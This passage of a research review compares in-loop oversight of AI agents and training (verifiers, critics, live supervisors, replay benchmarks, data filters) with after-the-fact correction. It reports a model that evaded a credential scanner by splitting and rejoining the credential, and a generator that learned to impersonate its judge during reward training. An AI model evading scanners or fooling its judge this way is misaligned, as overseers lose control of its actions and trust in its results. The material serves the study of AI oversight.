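A cleaner comparison keeps the overseer the same and changes only when it acts. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, did this with agents that operate websites and desktop software. The overseer was a verifier model that received the agent's screenshots and actions, judged whether the work was on track, and gave written feedback. It checked the run every five steps in one condition and only when the agent tried to stop in the other.

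The team used two versions of the verifier. The ordinary version approved too much. On the web tasks, it recognised only 47% of failed runs in a separate test on finished work. The improved version first describes how people usually carry out such a task, before it sees what the agent did, and only then judges the run. It recognised 71%. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Tasks | Verifier | No verifier | Check at the end | Check every five steps | In-loop gap |
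|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop (OSWorld) | Ordinary | 21.7 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 0.9 |
| Desktop (OSWorld) | Improved | 21.7 | 24.9 | 26.5 | 1.6 |
| Web (VisualWebArena) | Ordinary | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 0.8 |
| Web (VisualWebArena) | Improved | 45.0 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 0.9 |

All four gaps favour checking during the run, but each is small enough to be due to chance. Verifier quality mattered much more than timing on the web tasks, where the improved verifier added 7.9 points to the result of checking at the end. A verifier that approves half of all failures will often find nothing to correct, whether it checks during the run or at the end.

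Andrade and colleagues argue that regular checks are most useful where actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a file. Their results on desktop tasks are mixed across applications. With the improved verifier, checking every five steps raised success from 36% to 47% in an e-mail program and from 9% to 13% on tasks that use several applications. But it lowered success from 35% to 29% in presentation software and from 62% to 57% in a code editor. Each application accounts for only a small share of the 369 desktop tasks, so these differences are weak evidence for or against the argument.

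The two conditions differ in more than timing. Regular checks mean more calls to the verifier and more feedback for the agent, and the team did not give the other condition the same amount of computation. Regular checks also have a disadvantage, because a verifier in the middle of a run has less of the run to evaluate. Similarly, the chemistry verifier of Polat and colleagues caught more errors in finished answers than in its correction runs.

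In the main supervision experiment, the improved verifier wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure, or about one for every nine wrong rejections. A poor verifier can still do harm. A simulated robot arm completed its whole task in 24% of attempts without supervision, 16% with the ordinary verifier, and 32% with the improved one.

### The same instruction at different times

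*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested many more ways to schedule checking. A harness is the software that runs an agent, passes it tool results and decides when to accept its work. The study compared 17 designs across seven coding models, on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software issues. Each model had three attempts per task.

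Without prompting, the agents seldom checked their changes. Only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files on Terminal-Bench led to a recognisable check before the next edit. Several designs therefore tell the agent to run what it has changed and read the actual output, because merely rereading code is not evidence that it works. Some give this instruction at the start, some send it as a reminder after each edit, and some send it when the agent tries to finish. The reminders stop after four. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points compared with no instruction, were:

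| Instruction sent as | Tasks | At the start | After each edit | On finishing | Edit minus finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Terminal-Bench | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| System message | SWE-bench | 3.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| User message | Terminal-Bench | 1.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| User message | SWE-bench | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

A system message comes from the operator of the software, and a user message appears to come from the person who set the task. The wording of the instructions also differs slightly between columns. Differences of two or three points could be chance with this number of attempts, so the last column shows no consistent in-loop gap.

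Reminders on every third turn after the first edit did about as well as reminders after each edit, raising accuracy by 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.1 on SWE-bench. Reminders also lowered cost, since agents that received them wrote 14% to 25% less text on Terminal-Bench and 7% to 10% less on SWE-bench than agents with no instruction.

Acting somewhat earlier did seem to help when time was short. Two designs normally send their message when the agent tries to finish. In the early versions, the harness also sends it once 80% of the time limit has passed, which leaves some time for checking and repairs:

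| Message | Tasks | Only on finishing | Also at 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please recheck | Terminal-Bench | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Please recheck | SWE-bench | −0.3 | 4.1 |
| Work rejected | Terminal-Bench | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Work rejected | SWE-bench | 4.1 | 6.2 |

All four results are better with the early version, but timing may not be the reason. The harness sends the ordinary recheck message only when the model tries to finish, and in many runs it never does. On Terminal-Bench, only 50% of runs by the model Kimi-K2.7-Code reached that point. The early version also reaches some of the other runs, so the gains may come from more runs getting a message.

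The rejection message is also much like a placebo, because it says an automated check found the task incomplete and tells the agent to keep working, but the harness sends it without checking anything. On Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after an ordinary rejection and usually changed some files. The early version's gain of about 6 points therefore shows that more work on an apparently finished task can help even without a critic. However, the rejection designs cost 60% to 76% more than the baseline on Terminal-Bench and 48% to 56% more on SWE-bench.

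### Independent review of the finished work

The largest gains in the study came from a critic that acts only after the agent has finished. The critic is a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, that starts with no memory of the run and sees the task and the agent's changes. It can run its own tests in the agent's working environment but may not alter the work. If it objects, the agent gets its findings and revises. The harness then accepts the next version without another review.

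In two of the four designs, the critic also sees the agent's full session, including its reasoning and actions. The designs differ too in whether the critic works only from the requirements of the task or also tries to disprove the agent's claims. The gains in percentage points were:

| Critic works from | Sees the full session? | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | No | 6.9 | 6.6 |
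| Requirements and claims | No | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Requirements | Yes | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Requirements and claims | Yes | 8.4 | 6.1 |

Review cost 13% to 25% more than the baseline on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% more on SWE-bench. Compared with the early rejection message, which contains no findings, review was up to 3.5 points better on Terminal-Bench but at best about equal on SWE-bench. The critic's main advantage over making the agent continue may therefore be its lower cost.

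The difference was clearer on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game. Human raters compared the results with those of an agent without extra checking, without knowing which was which. Review won more comparisons than it lost, by a margin of 13 to 24 percentage points. This margin was −3 for reminders and +3 for an early request to recheck.

Showing the critic more of the session did not reliably improve results. Seeing the full session raised Terminal-Bench scores by about 2.5 points, but on SWE-bench it raised scores by 1.0 point in one pair of designs and lowered them by 2.7 in the other. On the visual tasks, critics that saw only the changes did better in both pairs. This fits the essay experiment by Jane Pan and colleagues, in which a judge that shared its history with the author became less reliable.

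These results are the strongest evidence in the study for waiting until the work is complete, but they don't isolate the effect of timing. The reminders prompt the agent to check its own work, while the review uses another model. Zhang and colleagues did not test having that same critic review each edit, so the gain could come from the change of critic, the later timing, or both.

Individual runs illustrate the possible benefits of both late and early correction. In one, an agent had translated an old COBOL program into Python, and the translation passed the agent's tests. The critic tried a transaction larger than the account balance and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the original did not, which broke the format of the record. The agent fixed the error and passed. The critic needed a working program to find this error, so a much earlier review would have missed it.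 In another run, the critic correctly found that a program did not finish cleaning up after someone cancelled it, but the agent ran out of time before it could fix this.

### What was equal, and where depth varied

The comparisons differ in what they hold constant:

| Comparison | Same overseer? | Same information? | Same computation? | Did depth vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues: correct or faulty history | No overseer | Does not apply | Not reported; histories had the same number of turns | Yes, up to 100 turns |
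| Elimelech and colleagues: live checking or none | Only one condition had one | Does not apply | Nearly, 6–7% more tokens with checking | No |
| Han and colleagues: PASR or Self-Refine | Same base model, but only PASR had training | No, the late reviser sees a complete answer | No | No |
| Andrade and colleagues: every five steps or at the end | Yes | No, the early check sees less of the run | No, more checks during the run | Not for the in-loop gap |
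| Zhang and colleagues: reminders or instruction on finishing | Yes, the agent itself | No, the agent has done more work by the end | No, up to four messages or one | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: reminders or independent review | No | No | No | Only for review |

None of them measures the in-loop gap at more than one depth. Two do contain results on how late checking changes with depth.

Zhang and colleagues allowed up to one, two or four rounds of review on Terminal-Bench, using the critic that tests the agent's claims but doesn't see the full session. Each round started from a version that the agent considered complete. Average accuracy was 56.8% without review, and 62.7%, 65.6% and 66.1% with up to one, two and four rounds. The first round therefore accounted for 5.9 points of the 9.3-point gain. Results varied widely between models. Allowing a second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy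 from 59.5% to 70.2%, but Kimi-K2.7-Code's fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

The improvement may not have come from building on earlier rounds. Having four critics review the same version separately, then revising once, reached 65.8%, which was almost as good as four rounds and cost 19% less.

Andrade and colleagues instead measured how well a verifier judges finished runs of different lengths, so depth here means the number of agent steps. On desktop tasks, ordinary verifiers recognised 41% of failures in runs of up to 10 steps and 89% in runs of more than 30. The improved method raised these figures to 61% and 94%. Taken at face value, this would mean that late checking gets easier as runs get longer.

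However, most of the longer runs had gone badly wrong. Agents succeeded in 54% of the shortest runs but only 2% of the longest. In the long failures, they had often opened irrelevant programs or deleted files, and such errors are easy to spot. Andrade and colleagues point out that testing the effect of length itself would require tasks that need many steps even when the agent does well, and agents capable of completing them. In such a run, the late verifier would have to find a single wrong step among dozens of good ones.

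## Replaying agent runs to compare prevention with diagnosis

To find out what a correction achieved in a long agent run, one would like to see the run twice, identical up to one action and free to differ after it. Counterfactual replay comes close to this. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis carry it out as follows:

1. An agent attempts a task while the software records every action and its result. A checking program finds that the agent failed.
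2. An overseer names one step of the run and one replacement action.
3. The software resets the agent's simulated workplace and repeats the recorded actions up to that step. It verifies that every result matches the record exactly.
4. The software carries out the replacement action. The same agent sees the result and continues alone until it declares the task complete or runs out of steps. The software repeats this five times, because the agent may choose differently each time.
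5. For the placebo, the software restarts the agent five times from the same step with its original action.

Canale and Soulis's score, causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. The overseer can't send the agent advice, because the software discards explanations and shortens other free text. For example, the overseer can make the agent open a policy document but can't tell it what to conclude.

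### One failure, thirteen diagnoses

In one task, a customer wanted compensation for late deliveries. The agent, running on the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, issued refunds, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checker found only one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail. Thirteen models then diagnosed the failure:

| Replacement action | Models choosing it | Success with replacement | Success of placebo | Causal repair |
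|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last row shows what the placebo adds. The agent would have succeeded three times in five if the overseer had left the refund alone, so changing it did harm. Without the placebo, that change would score zero, the same as a harmless correction that didn't work.

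The placebo rates also show why both arms must restart at the same step. An agent restarted at step 42 can write a new e-mail, but one restarted at step 43 sends the faulty e-mail again, which presumably explains its lower success rate.

Five continuations per arm give only a rough score for one failure. If the replacement made no difference and six of the ten continuations succeeded, chance would split those successes five to one between the arms about 5% of the time. The benchmark therefore averages scores over many failures.

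### How the benchmark selects its failures

The simulated company has customers, orders, refunds, stock and internal documents, and its tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. Small models made 792 first attempts. Canale and Soulis kept failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts, then dropped those it often recovered from when restarted. This left 62 failed runs of 33 to 152 steps. They also selected 25 successful runs as controls to see how often a live supervisor interrupts good work.

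The selection removes failures that another try would often fix, which leaves more room for a correction to help. In ordinary use, some failures are one-off slips, so the placebo would probably succeed more often and causal repair would be lower.

Accounting for the placebo lowered the diagnosing models' scores by only 2 to 12 points at the steps they chose, less than its 27.7% success rate from random steps suggests. This still changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro would rank fourth of the 13 models by raw success, but it ranks ninth by causal repair.

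### Diagnosis and live supervision

Grok 4.7 had the highest diagnosis score, +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence about which model diagnoses best. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model in any continuation.

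Five models also supervised the recorded runs live, each with at most one intervention per run. Four of the five had also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterwards:

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live supervision | Difference (95% interval) | Failing runs interrupted | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
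| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to 6) | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to 7) | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to 14) | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | – | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's difference is significant, but the other three intervals are too wide to rule out a difference of about 10 points in at least one direction.

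The supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run and few successful ones, so recognising trouble was not their main difficulty. Distrust of weaker agents does not seem to explain this result, although a stronger agent produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures. When Canale and Soulis tested extra successful runs by the weaker agents, the supervisors interrupted 8% of the weaker agents' successes and 18% of the stronger agent's, the opposite of what such distrust would produce.

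### Why the difference doesn't measure timing

A live supervisor has less information than a later diagnoser and can act only before irreversible actions, but the limit on where it can act probably explains little of the 14.5-point gap. When GPT-6.1 Sol diagnosed runs afterwards and could choose any step, it chose one before an irreversible action in 56 of 62 cases. Its causal repair averaged +48.2 on those 56. Even if the other six diagnoses had scored zero, its overall average would have been +43.5, far above its live score. This assumes that the model would have given the same 56 answers under the live rule, which Canale and Soulis did not test.

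Missing information is a more plausible explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted all 62 failing runs, so it did not need to be told that something was wrong. But it tended to use its single intervention early, about a third of the way through on average. In 40% of runs, it intervened before the step it later named in its own diagnosis. In 81% of its live interventions, it made the agent read something instead of redoing the pending action, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could then read the document and still repeat its mistake. A supervisor that could see the whole run would know when it was better to wait.

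The amount of reasoning may matter too. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 1,000 tokens at each irreversible action, compared with 5,900 and 8,700 for the two best live supervisors. In a separate test of diagnosis, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4 at maximum reasoning effort. That increase is as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's gap between the two roles.

Reading the 14.5 points as an effect of timing also has a more basic problem. The diagnoser judges a completed run, but replay then takes the company back to the middle of it, as though the wrong refund had never gone out. A real company can't do this. Both scores therefore measure corrections that take effect during the run, and only the diagnoser's are chosen with hindsight.

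One of the other tests in *ReplayRCA* comes closer to real after-the-fact correction. Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol replace the last action of every run, to check whether always blaming the last step would earn a good score. In these runs the last action is the agent's declaration that the task is complete. By then all the other work is done, and every refund and e-mail stands. On the same 62 failures, the three results were:

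| When the correction takes effect | What GPT-6.1 Sol knows | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|
| During the run | The run so far | +30.6 |
| During the run | The whole run, and that it failed | +45.2 |
| At the end | The whole run, and that it failed | +28.1 |

With the same information, being free to act earlier added 17.1 points (95% interval 6 to 28), while losing hindsight subtracted 14.5. Because these effects nearly cancel, a raw comparison would put live supervision only 2.5 points ahead of correction at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

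The test covers only one model, though, and it puts late correction at a disadvantage. A single action at the end can't undo several wrong refunds, and the overseer, unlike most after-the-fact critics, can't explain to the agent what went wrong. A full factorial design would also need a condition in which the late correction is chosen without hindsight.

### Does the gap change with run length?

*ReplayRCA* doesn't report its results by run length, so it doesn't show how the difference between the two roles changes with depth, counted here in agent steps. Splitting the 62 failures into a shorter and a longer half would not help much. Judging by the interval for GPT-6.1 Sol, that model's difference would have to change by about 18 points between the halves to be distinguishable from noise.

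The closest breakdown to one by depth is by where in the run the diagnosers chose to act. Causal repair averaged 47 points for steps in the first quarter, 27 for steps in the third quarter and 90 for the final step. The last figure is high because models chose the final step mainly when a single action was missing at the end. Relative position is also a poor substitute for depth, because step 38 is a quarter of the way through the longest run but later than the last step of the shortest.

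Causal repair averaged 73.5 points when the agent had only left out a refund and an e-mail, but 13.4 when the checker found three or more kinds of fault. This suggests that if longer runs contain more separate mistakes, a single correction will achieve less in them, no matter when the overseer makes it. Several corrections might then help more, but the benchmark allows only one.

### Corrections that go out of date

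A written comment stays in the model's context and can influence later decisions after the facts have changed, whereas a replacement action leaves no advice behind. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested written corrections on AI systems making decisions about patients, using 300 cases from a Chinese hospital, a US hospital and a set of teaching cases.

The software releases each patient's test results in order. At each decision point, the system gives a diagnosis and recommends tests, treatment and next steps. A judge model finds the first decision that needs correcting. Chen and colleagues then freeze the history up to that decision and run the next two decision points under four conditions. The system receives no correction (the placebo), a bare instruction to reconsider, a structured correction, or the same correction in prose. The structured correction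 states the problem, the right action and the reasons.

Clinicians rated 150 of these events without knowing which continuation had received which feedback. The results, as percentages of events, include:

| Feedback | Original error resolved at the next decision | New potentially unsafe problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Bare rejection | 24.8 | 19.7 |
| Structured correction | 73.6 | 30.2 |

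Rejecting the clinical systems' decisions with no further information did almost nothing. The same kind of rejection seemed to help in the coding experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, but those agents could run their programs and look for the fault. The clinical systems had no such way to test their decisions. The content of the correction helped them, and its format hardly mattered, since the prose version resolved 72.6% of the errors.

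Corrections with content were also followed by new problems more often than bare rejections were, by 10.5 points (95% interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of events with a structured correction ended in a safe recovery, meaning that the system resolved the error, made a defensible next decision and created no new potentially unsafe problem within two decisions. Scoring only the original error would have almost doubled the measured success rate.

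Chen and colleagues suggest that some corrections become stale. Suppose a system is corrected to withhold a blood thinner until a scan has ruled out bleeding. The next day the scan is clear, but the system still withholds the drug because of the correction. Consistent with this, claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection.

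Staleness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If each affected event had one new problem, those percentages would mean about 6 unsupported claims per 100 events after a correction and 3 after a rejection, and that difference would be roughly a third of the extra harm. The overall gap in new problems also grew little with time. In the judge model's ratings of 236 hospital events, new problems at the next decision were 15.6 points more common after a structured correction than after a bare rejection, and over two decisions they were 16.8 points more common. Two decisions are too few to show the effect over a long run, and the judge rated about twice as many decisions unsafe as the clinicians did.

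Faulty corrections could also contribute. The clinicians considered 72% of the corrections fully valid and thought 9% introduced a risk of their own. They confirmed the original error in only 84 of the 150 events, so some of the corrections may have been unnecessary. But new problems increased by about the same amount, 11 points, in those 84 events.

The overseer in this experiment acts early but with some hindsight. The judge model knows the patient's final diagnosis when it picks out the first error, and the model that writes the correction receives the judge's description of that error. A live overseer without the final diagnosis might do worse, as GPT-6.1 Sol did. But the experiment may understate what early correction prevents, because the patient records don't change in response to the AI's decisions. An uncorrected mistake can mislead the system later but can't make the patient sicker.

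The structured correction resolved 49.6 percentage points more of the original errors than the placebo did. This figure measures the effect of early correction on the targeted error one decision later. The difference between correcting during a case and correcting afterwards remains unknown, because no condition delayed correction until the case was over.

### A report from practice

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used internally, that works alone for long periods. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. Each step could look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, built new tests, gave users more control and added a monitor that reads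 the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company then restored limited access. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced even stronger monitoring, citing a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

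This uncontrolled account is good evidence that checks on single actions can miss a harmful sequence, and that a company can monitor whole sequences during real work. It can't show how much the monitor helped, since OpenAI changed several things at once, gives no catch rates and reports no replays without the new safeguards. Those replays would have been an important control because, as OpenAI notes, the model may not attempt the same misaligned action every time. The company also says it has seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, but it could report only what it had detected.

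## Oversight inside training and self-modification loops

When OpenAI found that its model had got past a scanner, it trained the model further. Unlike an edit to a single answer, this kind of correction affects everything the model does afterwards. In this section, depth means the number of training steps (small updates to the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or training generations. For agents that add to their own instructions, it means the number of rules they have kept.

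A wrong sign on line 3 of a solution is easy to fix. But once a model has learned the mistake from that solution, someone would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier saved version, which requires knowing when the mistake began.

Training also lets the generator adapt to the critic. In the mathematical model of repeated rounds, an error that the critic couldn't recognise stayed in the answer. But if training rewards every answer the critic accepts, it rewards that error too, and the generator makes it more often. A critic that catches 90% of the generator's errors at the start may therefore catch a much smaller share by the end, even if the critic stays the same.

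In this section, in-loop oversight means acting before training is finished, and after-the-fact correction means correcting the model or its output only after training ends. Most of the checks below examine finished answers, but they count as in-loop because they happen before those answers influence training.

### A critic inside the reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model (the generator) writes answers, another (the judge) rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a critic would stop the generator from learning to fool the judge. The generator, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, solved competition maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The generator started out slightly worse than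 the judge at these problems but soon became better.

In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first wrote a short objection, which the judge read before voting. If the generator earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. One model played both roles, and training improved it at both. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

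They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if its verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. In the baseline, this coefficient fell steadily while the reward kept rising, and the generator's true accuracy peaked and then declined. This is the reward hacking that Jane Pan and colleagues saw across refinement rounds, except that here training makes it part of the model. The generator learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 over the same period.

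With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only about 2 points higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Most of the critic's advantage therefore appeared later, as the baseline got worse. This matters because someone without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

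But the two versions were not quite at equal depth. To keep the debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. The same number of steps probably changed the generator less, so the hacking could simply have been delayed. Delay probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because both roles seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the steps and accuracy held up afterwards. A baseline with the lower learning rate would show how much of the benefit remains.

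A critic in the training loop is another model that can learn to exploit the judge. In this experiment, the critic often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct work. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about wording. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and others, on easier problems, in which the critic learned to mislead the judge and reward hacking got worse.

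Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a similar arrangement without any training. A stronger model answered coding or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, compared with hearing only the answering model's defence. It made no detectable difference in the other two.

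In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for example, the judge checked the work itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that having a critic can lead a judge to check less.

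Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. For a single set of labels, that is the whole benefit. In training, the generator learns from the wrong answers the judge accepts, so the same improvement could matter more as steps accumulate. Elasky and colleagues did not test this, and they explicitly leave open how useful debate is for training.

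The same caution applies to their finding that rebuttals hardly changed any verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their usual judge. But when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, adding a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts and the generator's accuracy more stable over training. This kind of benefit may not show up in a test on untrained models.

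### Filters on what a model learns from

Oversight can also decide which of a model's own solutions become training data. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) compared several filters over five rounds of self-training. In each round, the model Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school maths problems, a filter chose which to keep, and the model trained on those. The strictest filter required a correct final answer and checked the working. It recalculated arithmetic such as 9 × 5 = 45, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people.

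The model started at 80.5% accuracy on separate test problems. After each round, the percentages were:

| Solutions kept | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, at random | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Those with the most common answer | 84.0 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Those with the correct answer | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
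| Those with the correct answer and sound working | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

The strictest filter's advantage over random selection grew from 2.1 points to 17.8. Its advantage over checking only the answer grew from −0.6 points to 5.2, so a one-round experiment would have ranked the answer-only check higher. Zhang attributes this to lucky guesses, solutions that reach the right answer through faulty working. In the first round, the strictest filter rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers. Knowing the correct answers, by contrast, added less than 1 point over trusting the model's most common answer.

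The filter is less strict than its description suggests. It accepts a solution if 80% of the equations it can parse are correct, so a solution with five such equations can pass with one wrong. It parses only simple arithmetic and would miss the wrong expansion on line 3, which the equation checker of Elimelech and colleagues was built to catch. A solution with no parseable equations always passes the arithmetic check. The share of correct-answer solutions without any fell from about 22% in the first round to 12% in the fifth, so the model does not seem to have adapted by avoiding such equations.

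This is fairly good evidence that checking the working becomes more valuable over several generations, though it comes from one small model, and Zhang doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs. The training sets also differed in size. Random selection kept about 7,500 solutions in the first round, compared with 31,000 for the strictest filter and 47,000 for the answer check. But more data alone doesn't replace checking. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked arithmetic solutions did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from one-fiftieth as many examples. Using a perfect verifier to select solutions nearly doubled accuracy.

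### What repeated filtering converges to

If the verifier is imperfect, its own mistakes eventually limit the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove this for linear regression, where a model estimates the numbers θ* that relate inputs x to an output y:

y = xᵀθ* + noise

The verifier has its own belief about these numbers, θ_c, which the paper calls its knowledge centre. It accepts a data point if

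|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The left side is the difference between the point and the verifier's prediction. On the right, r sets how large that difference can be, and σ_c allows for noise. A smaller r makes the verifier more selective. In each generation, the current model produces data, the verifier discards some of it, and the next model learns from the rest.

Early generations can improve because a model trained on a few real examples has a large random error, which many filtered examples can reduce. But filtering also pulls the model towards the verifier's belief, θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate eventually converges to θ_c, however inaccurate the first model was. Changing r affects the speed of convergence but not the limit.

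Suppose the true number is 2, the verifier's estimate is 2.3, and the first model's estimate is 1.2. If each generation closes 30% of the remaining distance to the verifier's estimate, the model's error falls from 0.8 to about 0.04 after four generations. The error then grows as the model's estimate continues toward 2.3, reaching 0.27 after ten generations and approaching 0.3. A test that stopped at four generations would make the verifier look almost perfect. If the model had started at 1.9, its error would eventually have risen from 0.1 to about 0.3.

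Like the error floor for refinement rounds, the final error doesn't depend on where the model started, but here it comes from a lasting bias in what the verifier accepts. If the verifier were stricter but had the same bias, the model would only reach the wrong answer sooner.

The proof assumes a fixed verifier, conveniently arranged inputs and enough accepted data. Yi and colleagues also tested filtered retraining on an image generator that began with 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, while unfiltered retraining made them much worse. In Zhang's experiment, results with the answer check peaked at 86.6% and ended at 85.8%. This fits a plateau followed by a reversal, although the drop is small enough to be chance. Results with the strictest filter were still improving after five rounds, so the experiment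 ended too early to show their limit.

### Finding an error without a correct example

A filter can choose only from what the model already produces. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models*, show how much this can matter when a model draws charts. In each round, their model, which handles both text and images, draws charts from written requests and then reads its own drawings to find requirements they don't meet. It then writes plotting programs for new charts of the kinds it gets wrong. Software runs these programs and checks the results, and only charts that match their specifications become training examples for drawing.

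As a control, Wang and colleagues had the starting model draw two images for each of 15,320 requests and trained it on the one it rated higher. This raised its score by 0.5 points on charts with familiar words and by 1.2 points on a harder set. Training on program-drawn charts for the same requests raised the scores by 8.6 and 4.2 points. They conclude, "Finding an error does not supply a correct example to learn from." Polat and colleagues saw the same problem in chemistry, where a detector that could not supply the correct value found many more errors but did not improve accuracy.

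Over four rounds, the full method raised the score on familiar words from 45.7% to 60.2%, while continued training on the original data raised it only to 46.3%. When the same number of verified charts was spread evenly over all chart types, the score reached 56.7%, so aiming the charts at the model's errors added 3.5 points.

The model hardly became stricter at checking its own drawings. In a human audit, it accepted 34% of the requirements that people marked as unmet, both initially and after three rounds. Over the same rounds, its accuracy on errors deliberately planted in program-drawn charts rose from 56% to 87%. A verifier can thus improve greatly on its training material without catching more of the errors that matter. This leniency did limited harm here because the model's verdicts were used only to choose what to practise. If its approval had counted as proof of correctness, the model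 would have learned from many bad drawings.

The study also shows that diagnoses go out of date. Wang and colleagues tested a version that chose all its training data from the starting model's errors. Diagnosing the model again in each round beat this version on the harder set by 1.9, 3.1 and 3.7 points after rounds two, three and four. On familiar words, the advantage was at most 1.2 points. This test compares repeated diagnosis with a single early one, so it supports keeping oversight current but doesn't show how well a single late correction would have worked.

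Every chart was correct, but training on them together still harmed the model in ways that checking individual charts could not have found. In the third round, the team replaced the old vocabulary with a new one, and accuracy on the old category labels fell from 72% to 60%. Reintroducing older words reversed the loss. After four rounds, the model had also lost about 3 points on each of two tests of general image understanding.

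### Rules that pass one at a time

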